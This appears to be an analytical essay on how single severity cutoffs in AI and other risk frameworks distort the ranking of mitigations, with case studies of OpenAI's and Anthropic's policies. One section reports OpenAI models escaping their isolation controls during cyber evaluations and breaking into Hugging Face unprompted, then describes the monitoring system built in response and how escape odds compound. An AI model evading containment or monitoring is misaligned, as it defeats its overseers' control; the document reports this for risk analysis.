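# Single severity cutoffs in risk frameworks and their effect on mitigation priorities

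## How a severity cutoff can reorder mitigations

A severity cutoff is a single level of harm, usually a number of deaths or a sum of money, at which a risk framework starts to count an event or require action. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both set the cutoff at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage of over $1 billion, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. These figures come from *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Banking, insurance, nuclear regulation and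 disaster statistics use similar cutoffs.

Nobody can investigate every harm, so a severity cutoff helps narrow the list, and a cutoff that everyone knows in advance leaves less room for argument afterwards. Problems begin when the same cutoff is also used to decide which protective measures, or mitigations, to fund first. One mitigation may prevent a steady run of small accidents while another makes a very rare disaster less deadly, and either can count as worthless under a cutoff. Misranking occurs when a cutoff ranks mitigations differently from a stated measure of the whole range of possible harms. The measure has to be stated because there are several, and they can produce different rankings.

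### From a list of scenarios to a curve

The usual starting point is a definition of risk from nuclear engineering, given in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The paper treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario fills one row of a table with a description, a probability and an amount of damage, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets.

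The amounts of damage and their frequencies alone make up the harm distribution, which shows how often one expects harms of each size, from small to extreme. Sorting the rows from least to most severe and adding up the frequencies from the bottom row upwards shows how often harm reaches or passes each size in a year. A graph of these totals is an exceedance curve, which engineers call an FN curve when the horizontal axis shows deaths. The curve starts high on the left, where even the smallest harms count, and can only stay level or fall as it moves right. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, warns that analysts rarely know the true distribution of damage, so they approximate the curve from a limited set of scenarios.

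Expected harm summarizes the exceedance curve in one number, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its yearly frequency. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, publishes this quantity as "average annual loss" and calculates it as the area under the curve. The two calculations agree because an event that kills 1,000 people raises the curve at every size from 1 death to 1,000, and so adds 1,000 times its yearly frequency to the area.

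Applying a cutoff means reading the curve at one point. Expected deaths, the area under the curve, are the sum of its values at one death, two deaths, three deaths, and so on. Ranking mitigations by expected deaths therefore gives equal weight to every possible cutoff.

Kaplan and Garrick would also have rejected expected harm as a definition of risk. They found the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, and they held that a single number "is not a big enough concept" to describe risk. In their example, two designs have risk curves that cross because one has more small accidents and the other has more large ones. Nobody can say which risk is greater without first deciding how much each size of harm matters. Banks and insurers often settle this by using the tail average, which is the average loss over a fixed share of outcomes,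 counted from the worst.

If one mitigation leaves the exceedance curve lower than another does at every size, expected harm favours it and no cutoff can reverse the order. A cutoff and expected harm can rank the two mitigations differently only if their curves cross.

### Four jobs for one number

A severity cutoff can serve any of four purposes. Some cutoffs decide which risks a framework covers. The Frontier Model Forum's report lists severity as one of four features that bring a risk within an AI company's safety framework, and notes that developers have no shared standard figure for it. Other cutoffs require a company to take extra precautions once they are crossed. A cutoff can also set the point beyond which an activity must stop or may not begin, or create a duty to report an event after it has happened.

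In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists from government, business, academia and civil society about 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose and metric, but were divided on how to set them.

Triggers and limits for AI come in two main forms, which are easy to confuse with each other and with a severity cutoff. One is the risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation has had such limits for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued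 safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, and uses that ability as a stand-in for risk. It contains no figure for harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies mostly rely on this second form of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes the preference to the difficulty of the alternative, since AI has little accident history from which to estimate probabilities and may fail in ways nobody has seen. The two forms can work together, and Koessler and colleagues propose using risk modelling to help set capability thresholds.

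A severity cutoff is only half of a risk threshold because it leaves out likelihood. It is a tolerable test of scope, provided that analysts then weigh the whole harm distribution of whatever is in scope. It can also become a measure of success without anybody intending it, and it is a poor one. If only events at or above the cutoff bring duties or penalties, a company with a fixed safety budget gets credit for a mitigation only to the extent that it makes those events rarer. This implicitly ranks mitigations by how much they reduce the yearly frequency of such events.

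### Four mitigations for one hazard

Suppose a hazard kills 10 people once a year, 1,000 people once in 100 years and 1,000,000 people once in 20,000 years. The small events contribute 10 expected deaths a year, the middle ones another 10, and the largest 50, for a total of 70. Four mitigations are available at the same cost. Mitigation A prevents 80% of the small events, B prevents half of the middle ones, and C prevents 80% of the largest. D caps the death toll of the largest events at 50,000 each but doesn't prevent any events.

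The table gives the expected deaths each mitigation avoids per year and the number of events it removes from the count at three cutoffs. The counts are per 100,000 years so that they are whole numbers.

| Mitigation | Expected deaths avoided per year | Fewer events of 10 or more deaths | Fewer events of 1,000 or more | Fewer events of 1,000,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prevents 80% of small events | 8 | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
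| B: prevents half of middle events | 5 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| C: prevents 80% of largest events | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: caps largest events at 50,000 deaths | 47.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The mitigations rank D, C, A, B by expected deaths avoided. A cutoff at 10 deaths changes the order to A, B, C, D, which puts the best mitigation last. A cutoff at 1,000 deaths puts B first, although B avoids the fewest expected deaths. D ties with A at zero in this ranking because an event with 50,000 deaths is still far above the cutoff. Only the cutoff at 1,000,000 deaths puts D and C in the first two places, and it doesn't distinguish A from B.

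C ranks first at cutoffs from 1,001 to 50,000 deaths, a range that the table's three cutoffs miss. In that range, B's events no longer count, D's capped events still do, and only C removes any counted events. Each of the four mitigations therefore ranks first at some cutoff: A up to 10 deaths, B from 11 to 1,000, C from 1,001 to 50,000, and D from 50,001 to 1,000,000. This is to be expected, since all six pairs of curves cross.

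For this hazard, the cutoff determines which mitigation is chosen. The 50-death cutoff in the two American state laws would select B. The British register's cutoff of "more than 1,000" deaths would select C, whereas "1,000 or more" would select B. The result is this sensitive partly because the hazard has only three sizes of event. With a smoother distribution, the shift from B to C would be gradual, but it would still occur.

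The choice of cutoff can also be fairly improvised. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) had no definition of "severe harm" from the company. They looked at the New York law's figure of 50 people and a British security agency's band of 101 to 1,000 deaths, and assumed a cutoff of 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or a billion in economic impact. All of those death figures fall in the range where B leads.

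### Where the wrong order comes from

Preventing harms below the cutoff earns a mitigation no credit. Mitigation A saves eight lives a year with near certainty, but it scores zero at any cutoff above 10 deaths. Excluding small accidents is reasonable where other rules cover them and somebody enforces those rules. Dividing the work between frameworks in this way gives no reason to think that the eight lives matter less.

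A single cutoff counts all harms above it alike. At a cutoff of 1,000 deaths, B removes 500 events from the count and C removes 4, a ratio of 125 to 1. But each event C prevents is a thousand times as deadly as each one B prevents, so C prevents eight times as many expected deaths. Mitigations that make events smaller without preventing them rank lowest. Anterola and colleagues model expected harm from AI misuse as a product of three factors: the number of attacks attempted in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm per success. Halving any factor halves expected harm, but halving the harm per success doesn't change the count unless it brings an event below the cutoff.

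Under a severity cutoff, repeated small harms are never added together. In the example, the small events kill 1,000 people over a century, as many as one middle event, but at a cutoff of 1,000 none of them counts. Some frameworks make this explicit with a single-incident rule, which counts harm only if it comes from one event. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 has such a rule for property damage, which makes its threshold hard to compare with annual cybercrime figures. The FBI's complaint centre received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, more than sixteen times the law's $1 billion threshold. But those losses were spread over 859,532 complaints, with an average loss of about $19,000, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Whether any of them could count would depend on how an incident is defined, since a thousand frauds by one gang using one AI tool might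 be one incident or a thousand.

A severity cutoff can miss harms that accumulate across AI models, as well as across incidents. The Frontier Model Forum uses "risk creep" to describe a series of models that each increase risk too little to cross a threshold but together may increase it a great deal.

### How rare is the rarest event?

Measured by expected deaths, the cutoffs have performed poorly so far. But the ranking by expected deaths changes if the largest event is ten times rarer, occurring once in 200,000 years instead of once in 20,000, and everything else stays the same. C then avoids 4 expected deaths a year and D avoids 4.75, while A still avoids 8 and B still avoids 5. The order becomes A, B, D, C, so C and D, which were far ahead, now rank last.

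None of the cutoff rankings has moved. A still leads at 10 deaths, B at 1,000 and D at 1,000,000.

By expected deaths, D is the best choice if the largest event happens more often than once in 118,750 years, and A is the best if it happens less often. Experience will not settle which is true. A 300-year record would have a 98.5% chance of containing no such event if the true rate were once in 20,000 years, and a 99.9% chance if it were once in 200,000, so a record without one is almost no evidence either way. The ranking by expected harm therefore depends on the least certain number in the calculation, which is the main argument for a cutoff. People can estimate the frequency of moderately bad events from past ones. Estimating the frequency of the most severe events is even harder for frontier AI, and Ziosi and colleagues list the lack of historical data on low-probability, high-severity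 risks among the field's unsolved problems.

It is a good argument, but there are two things to say against it. The first comes from Kaplan and Garrick, who thought that uncertainty about a frequency belonged inside the analysis. Their fuller definition of risk replaces the single curve with a family of curves, each with a probability attached, and they proposed the same treatment for scenarios that nobody has yet thought of. In the example, somebody torn evenly between the two rates would use the average, and D would avoid about 26 expected deaths a year, still more than three times as many as A. D keeps its lead unless one gives the higher rate a probability below about 8%. So a person can be very unsure how rare the largest event is and still have a clear ranking by expected deaths. (The probabilities are a matter of judgement, of course, and two honest analysts may differ by more than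 a factor of ten.)

The other reply is that a stable ranking need not be a good one. With the cutoff at 1,000 deaths, B ranks first whatever the frequency of the largest event. By expected deaths, B never ranks first, because A always saves eight lives a year and B saves five. This cutoff removes the ranking's dependence on that uncertain frequency, but its first choice is wrong at every possible frequency. The cutoff at 10 deaths does better because it ranks A first, which is right whenever the largest event is rare enough. Robustness is a reason to want some measure that does not depend heavily on the extreme tail, but it is a much weaker reason to want any particular cutoff.

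### How much of the harm lies above the line

With three sizes of event, one can see at a glance where the harm is. For real hazards, sizes vary continuously, and a common model for them is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. Let x0 be the smallest harm in the model. The share of events that reach or pass a size x is then

(x0/x)^a

where the exponent a sets how quickly large events thin out. A low value of a means a heavy tail, in which very large events are rare but not nearly as rare as one might hope.

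To find the expected harm above a cutoff c, multiply each size above c by its frequency and add up. The calculus gives a/(a−1) × x0^a × c^(1−a) for the average event, as long as a is greater than 1. Setting c equal to x0 gives the total, a/(a−1) × x0. Divide the one by the other and most of it cancels, so that the share of expected harm from events at or above the cutoff is

(x0/c)^(a−1).

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) derives the same result for wealth, where it gives the share of all money held by people richer than a given amount. (Newman's exponents are higher by one because they describe the density of the distribution, not the exceedance curve.) At a = 1.1, roughly the value for the richest Americans in 2003, the top fifth of the population would own about 86% of the wealth.

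| Exponent a | Events at or above 50 × x0 | Expected harm at or above 10 × x0 | Expected harm at or above 50 × x0 | Expected harm at or above 1,000 × x0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 63% | 46% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 32% | 14% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

If the smallest event kills one person, the columns for 50 × x0 describe a cutoff of 50 deaths. At a = 2, this cutoff leaves out 98% of expected deaths, so any mitigation that works on ordinary accidents will look useless. At a = 1.2, it leaves out 54%. Fewer than one event in a hundred reaches the cutoff, but those events account for nearly half of expected deaths, so concentrating on them begins to look sensible.

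As the tail gets heavier, leaving out events below the cutoff matters less, but treating all events above it as equal matters more. The Pareto distribution has the same shape above any cutoff as it has above x0, so the last column also gives the share of harm above the cutoff that comes from events at least a thousand times as large as the cutoff. At a = 1.2, that share is a quarter, and it comes from about one in 4,000 of the events that cross the cutoff. A mitigation that prevented all of these events would remove a quarter of the harm above the cutoff but reduce the count of crossings by only 0.025%. At a = 2, the same mitigation would remove a thousandth of the harm, so its low score would be roughly right.

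### When the average has no value

The formula fails when a is 1 or less because the total it divides by is infinite. Ever larger events add enough to keep the sum growing without limit. Newman explains that any finite set of records still has a finite average, but an occasional huge event outweighs everything before it, so the average varies widely between sets and one set's average is no guide to another's. One of Newman's examples is wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population, with an exponent equivalent to a = 0.8.

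The number of people alive sets a ceiling on deaths, which makes expected harm finite, but its value then depends mostly on the ceiling. If a = 0.8, the smallest event kills one person and the ceiling is eight billion, the average event kills about 380 people. Lowering the ceiling to 800 million reduces the average to about 240, even though the record of past events is the same. With the higher ceiling, events that kill more than a million people account for about 84% of the expected harm.

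Under these conditions, ranking mitigations by expected deaths is close to ranking them by their effect on the worst events imaginable, for which there is no data. The frequency of events past a cutoff remains finite and fairly easy to estimate whatever the exponent, which is a second argument for using a cutoff. But the drawback of a cutoff is also greatest under these conditions. Only about one in 2,800 of the events that pass a cutoff of 50 deaths would also pass a million, and counting crossings would give those few almost no weight.

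Pandemics may be a hazard of this sort. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined the death tolls of historical epidemics and found them so erratic that, they argued, the tail risk overrides conclusions from standard epidemic models. They used a method from their work on war casualties to produce a large but finite estimate of the risk. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the exponent clearly below 1 and warns against basing risk management on the expected average. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that a power law may fit, but that distributions without a fat tail could explain the same deaths equally well. If Corral is right, the historical record does not settle whether the average size of an epidemic is a usable number, and ranking pandemic mitigations by expected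 deaths assumes that it is.

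## OpenAI: one company with two severity lines

OpenAI applies two severity cutoffs to largely the same models. The higher one comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. This framework covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The lower cutoff comes from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its duties under California's AI law and the European Union's AI Act. The risks in this second framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

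If "thousands" begins at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at 200 billion, the higher cutoff is 40 times the lower one for deaths and 200 times for money. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would be 50 times the lower cutoff but only a quarter of the higher one. The cutoffs also imply different dollar values per death, $100 million for the higher ($200 billion for 2,000 deaths) and $20 million for the lower ($1 billion for 50 deaths).

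When OpenAI (2026) announced the second framework, it wrote that the first "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the newer document doesn't replace the older one. The 50-death figure is also a less strict boundary than it appears, because OpenAI's definition "includes" such risks and does not rule out others.

### Five tests for a tracked category

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pays closest attention to a short list of abilities called tracked categories. Since 2025 these have been biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability joins the list if it creates a risk that passes five tests, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework by Meta.

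The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the ability to a severe harm. It must be measurable, so that tests of the model closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe, with at least one believable scenario that reaches the cutoff. It must be "net new", which means that nobody could have produced the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Last, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to prevent it after the event that causes it.

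The severity cutoff is therefore one of five tests that decide what the framework covers. Capability thresholds then determine when safeguards are required. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI will not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm with no real precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's top management makes the final decision. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable likelihood of harm at any stage.

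Whether an ability is on the list strongly affects its priority. OpenAI tests models for the tracked abilities before major releases and must write a report on the safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. An ability that fails one of the five criteria gets less scrutiny, however much total harm it does.

### Persuasion, out and back in

While OpenAI was drafting its framework, its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, named "individualized persuasion" as one of four priority areas for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion at four levels. A model at the low level writes content about as persuasive as a poor article, and one at the medium level matches an ordinary op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A model at the high level is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections.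 A model at the critical level could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI committed not to release a model that still rated above medium with its safeguards in place.

In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list. It explained that the framework was for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It would handle them through its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The beta had included tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, and in 2025 both reappeared among the "research categories", which OpenAI studies without applying the full process.

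Thirteen months later, the Frontier Governance Framework gave "harmful manipulation" its own heading, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It covers manipulation in less detail than the other three categories, which are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three, and each has three tiers of model ability. It is still working out how to make these estimates for manipulation, which has no tiers. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release suits manipulation risks better than testing before release, and it was already doing something close to this in 2025.

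### How much the number explains

The three documents fit poorly with the first impression that a high severity cutoff excluded persuasion and a much lower one brought it back in.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "many individuals" dead or severely harmed | thousands dead or gravely injured | more than 50 dead |
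| Money | hundreds of billions of dollars | hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Single-incident rule | no | no | yes |
| Persuasion | tracked category with four levels | outside the framework | covered, without tiers |

OpenAI used the same dollar figure in 2023, when it tracked persuasion, and in 2025, when it stopped. The main change in 2025 was the list of five tests, and persuasion could fail several of them. Propaganda is much older than 2021, so the harm may not be net new, although OpenAI had stressed in the beta that models could make persuasive content almost free. Influence campaigns usually work slowly and other people can answer them, so the harm is hardly instantaneous and may not be irremediable. OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm but didn't go through the tests one by one. It also said that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society,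 a reason unrelated to severity.

The EU's Code of Practice is a simpler explanation for the return in 2026 than the lower severity cutoff. AI companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it lists harmful manipulation as a separate systemic risk. A company that follows it has to address manipulation regardless of its severity cutoff. The lower cutoff alone might not have been enough, since it is hard to think of a single incident of election interference that would clearly kill 51 people.

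Most people would call a stolen election a serious harm, and the beta treated it as one. But a cutoff measured in deaths and dollars misses it, however low the cutoff is set, because a stolen election has no death toll and no obvious price.

OpenAI's cutoff for deaths fell by a factor of about 40, but the abilities that trigger action in biology and cybersecurity hardly changed. The upper two tiers in the 2026 document repeat the High and Critical thresholds of 2025 almost word for word. In both documents, for instance, the second-highest level for biology covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

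The reverse happened between 2023 and 2025. While the dollar figure stayed put, OpenAI changed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had required a model that could find and develop working exploits "across all software projects", and it now required one that could do so in many well-protected critical systems, which is easier to reach. The release rules changed too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had already released something similar, whereas its previous limit had been medium. (Part of this is relabelling. The 2023 limit applied to the risk left over after safeguards, while the 2025 levels describe a model's ability without them.)

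The severity cutoff and the capability thresholds therefore change independently. OpenAI may never have derived the thresholds closely from the cutoff, or it may believe that a model able to help kill 50 people could usually help kill thousands. That belief is reasonable for contagious diseases, where the size of an outbreak depends mostly on the pathogen and the public response. Either way, the cutoff influences OpenAI's safeguards less than its place at the front of the framework suggests.

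### Ranking above the cutoff

OpenAI prioritizes some harms above its own cutoff over others. It builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological evaluations because of the "higher potential severity" of biological threats, and it uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. For the same reason, it prioritizes research on nuclear risks over research on radiological ones. The two capability thresholds for biology also partly reflect severity. OpenAI's stated worry at the High threshold is that terrorists will use known agents more often, while at the Critical threshold it is a new agent that could kill millions.

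This corrects one fault of a single cutoff, but ranking by potential severity leaves out likelihood. Suppose a chemical attack kills 2,000 people once every 50 years and a biological attack kills a million once every 100,000 years. Chemical attacks then cause 40 expected deaths a year and biological attacks cause 10. If the biological attack happens once every 10,000 years instead, it causes 100 expected deaths a year and should rank first. Ranking by potential severity puts biology first in both cases, so although OpenAI may well be right about biology, severity alone cannot establish it.

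OpenAI does consider likelihood elsewhere. Nuclear weapons could cause harm as severe as any OpenAI considers, yet since 2025 they have been only a research category. OpenAI's reasons are that a weapon requires fissile material, specialized equipment and classified expertise, and that the company cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

### The case for a high bar

OpenAI defends its higher cutoff in a footnote, saying that it wants to ensure that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude" and that its other safety measures address many harms below the cutoff. This argument is about limited attention, so one can accept it without believing that 500 deaths are unimportant. The Safety Advisory Group can read only a limited number of reports, and every new category brings more tests and safeguards to check. Problems that occur every week,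 with real victims and press coverage, could easily draw attention away from a catastrophe that has never happened.

The power law from the previous section gives a rough idea of when a high cutoff makes sense. If deaths follow it with an exponent of 1.2, a team that raises its cutoff from 50 deaths to 2,000 keeps only one in 84 of its cases, but those cases account for 48% of the expected deaths from all events above the old cutoff. With an exponent of 2, raising the cutoff is a terrible choice, because the team keeps only one case in 1,600 and 2.5% of the expected deaths. The case for a high cutoff therefore depends on a heavy tail, which OpenAI assumes without giving an estimate.

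The approach also depends on other safeguards to address harms below the cutoff. For persuasion, OpenAI names the measures it relies on, but they are weaker in form than those for a tracked category. The framework sets no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a release, and it requires no report on safeguards. Outsiders can also see less, because persuasion is no longer part of the preparedness findings that OpenAI promised in 2025 to keep publishing with each frontier model, though the company does publish reports on influence operations it has disrupted. The measures may be good, but someone has to check whether other safeguards cover each excluded harm, and the framework provides no way to do that.

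### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In its accounts, OpenAI mentions no deaths and gives no financial estimate of the damage. A loss anywhere near $1 billion seems unlikely, so the event appears to fall below both of the company's cutoffs, and very far below the higher one.

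OpenAI's response was still large. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, immediately after the incident, the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then decided for each kind of work whether to resume. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

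OpenAI also built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

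OpenAI was responding to both the break-in and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The first pause was a response to the break-in, and the monitoring of all Astra's tool use was a response to OpenAI's 7 August finding about the model. OpenAI cites both developments as reasons for slowing training and planning to change its Preparedness Framework, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the break-in alone would have led to those steps.

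### What a small event reveals about a large one

A break-in that does little damage can be good evidence about one that would do a lot. A model can cause severe harm by escaping only if it gets out of its test environment, nobody stops it in time, and it then does something disastrous. The yearly frequency of severe harm is the yearly frequency of escapes multiplied by the chances of the other two conditions.

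Suppose that before July someone was 90% confident that escapes happen about once in 100 years, and thought there was a 10% chance that they happen about once a year. A year with an escape is about 64 times as likely at the higher rate, so one escape raises the 10% to about 88% and the expected number of escapes from 0.11 to 0.88 a year. Suppose the same person had assumed that monitoring would catch nine in ten escapes, and now learns that nobody had switched it on. This makes an escape ten times as likely to go unstopped. Together, the two updates raise the estimated frequency of severe harm to about 80 times what it was, although no severe harm has occurred.

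Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the missing monitoring by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. This ranking of mitigations was wrong in at least one place. The severity cutoff doesn't seem to have been at fault, since the error was about a model's abilities. But the error came to light only through an actual event, and a company would much rather learn from an event of this size than from one that crosses the cutoff.

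A small event is evidence about a large one only where the two share some of their causes. The break-in is weak evidence about whether an escaped model would go on to do something disastrous, because these models hacked during a hacking test. It has almost no bearing on whether a novice could make a pathogen with a chatbot's help.

In this case they did, and OpenAI had described the connection beforehand. In 2025 it warned that models that could evade sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. The beta went further and presented its original categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision. A tripwire matters because of what it warns of, even if setting it off does little damage.

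All of this is compatible with a severity cutoff, as long as the cutoff limits only which outcomes count as severe and not which events staff record and investigate. OpenAI appears to keep the two separate. It describes its incident response plan as broad in scope, and analysts separately consider whether an incident meets the legal criteria for reporting. If the company had investigated only incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, it would have ignored the break-in. Evidence from such incidents is becoming more important because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

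### The missing rewrite

OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that extends beyond it. Press reports in August went further and described the framework as rewritten. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published a new version, so its definition of severe harm is still the one from April 2025.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update that text before any model reached a Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a judgement it made under the existing framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured, evidence-based arguments for safety before a major training run continues.

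OpenAI's latest proposal addresses ability and oversight but gives no new figure for harm. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a company post of 30 November that calls on AI developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. One sign that a model had reached a threshold would be its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be. Perplexity is easier to measure than the chance of a thousand deaths, but someone still has to decide how much harm the safeguards at each threshold should prevent.

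## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: severity without one number

Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe the worst harms in words, while OpenAI uses figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote as version 3.0 in February, is a voluntary plan for managing "catastrophic risk". In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses the term "in its plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It covers statutory figures, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

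Anthropic's footnote on the term "catastrophic" gives no number, but taken literally, it sets a higher cutoff than OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and far exceed California's cutoff of 50 deaths, but it probably wouldn't destabilize global systems. Yet Anthropic's thresholds cover existing chemical weapons. Either the company has only enormous attacks in mind, or it reads "catastrophic" more loosely than its examples suggest. The footnote allows the looser reading, because it says only that the term refers "generally" to such harms.

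### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The earlier versions, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), depended on who would get help from a model, and the table that set them out did not specify how large the harm had to be. In February 2026 Anthropic added a severity condition to both thresholds and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from them.

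| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help (version 3.0) | people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support |
| Severity (version 3.0) | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| What Anthropic plans to do itself | keep its current protections or improve on them | apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
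| What it recommends for the whole industry | a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | the same argument for well-funded, well-staffed attackers, probably with security against theft by states |

Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3, include classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls against model theft.

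The higher severity level changes Anthropic's recommendations much more than its own plans. For new weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop states from stealing a model. It does not promise to reach that level alone, arguing that a careful company that paused to build such defences could fall behind careless ones, leaving the world less safe. A hundredfold difference in potential deaths might therefore change Anthropic's own safeguards only modestly.

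### The May revision

Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May, "to better track the threat model of concern". It published version 3.4 in July and still listed it as current on 2 December. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In the test's scenario, the model helps a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

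The severity condition also fell, from harm "far beyond" COVID-19 to harm "comparable to or worse than" it. Suppose "far beyond" meant ten times as many deaths, and that deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 1.2. The old wording would then have left out 94% of the events at least as deadly as COVID-19. It would also have left out between a third and a half of the expected deaths from those events, depending on whether one caps the toll at the world's population. (COVID-19 is itself a blurry yardstick. Countries reported about seven million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths are at least twice as high.)

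The new threshold is not necessarily easier to reach. A model could significantly help a team of experts, as the February wording required, long before it could replace one of the world's best specialists. The revision loosened the condition on harm but apparently tightened the one on ability, and which change matters more depends on the model. The planned protections stayed the same.

### No threshold for cyberattacks

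Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 has a cyber threshold. The 2025 policy had at least put cyber operations under "ongoing assessment". Anthropic promised to test models for them and to consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It set no threshold because it was not yet clear what level of ability should trigger stronger safeguards, or what those safeguards should be.

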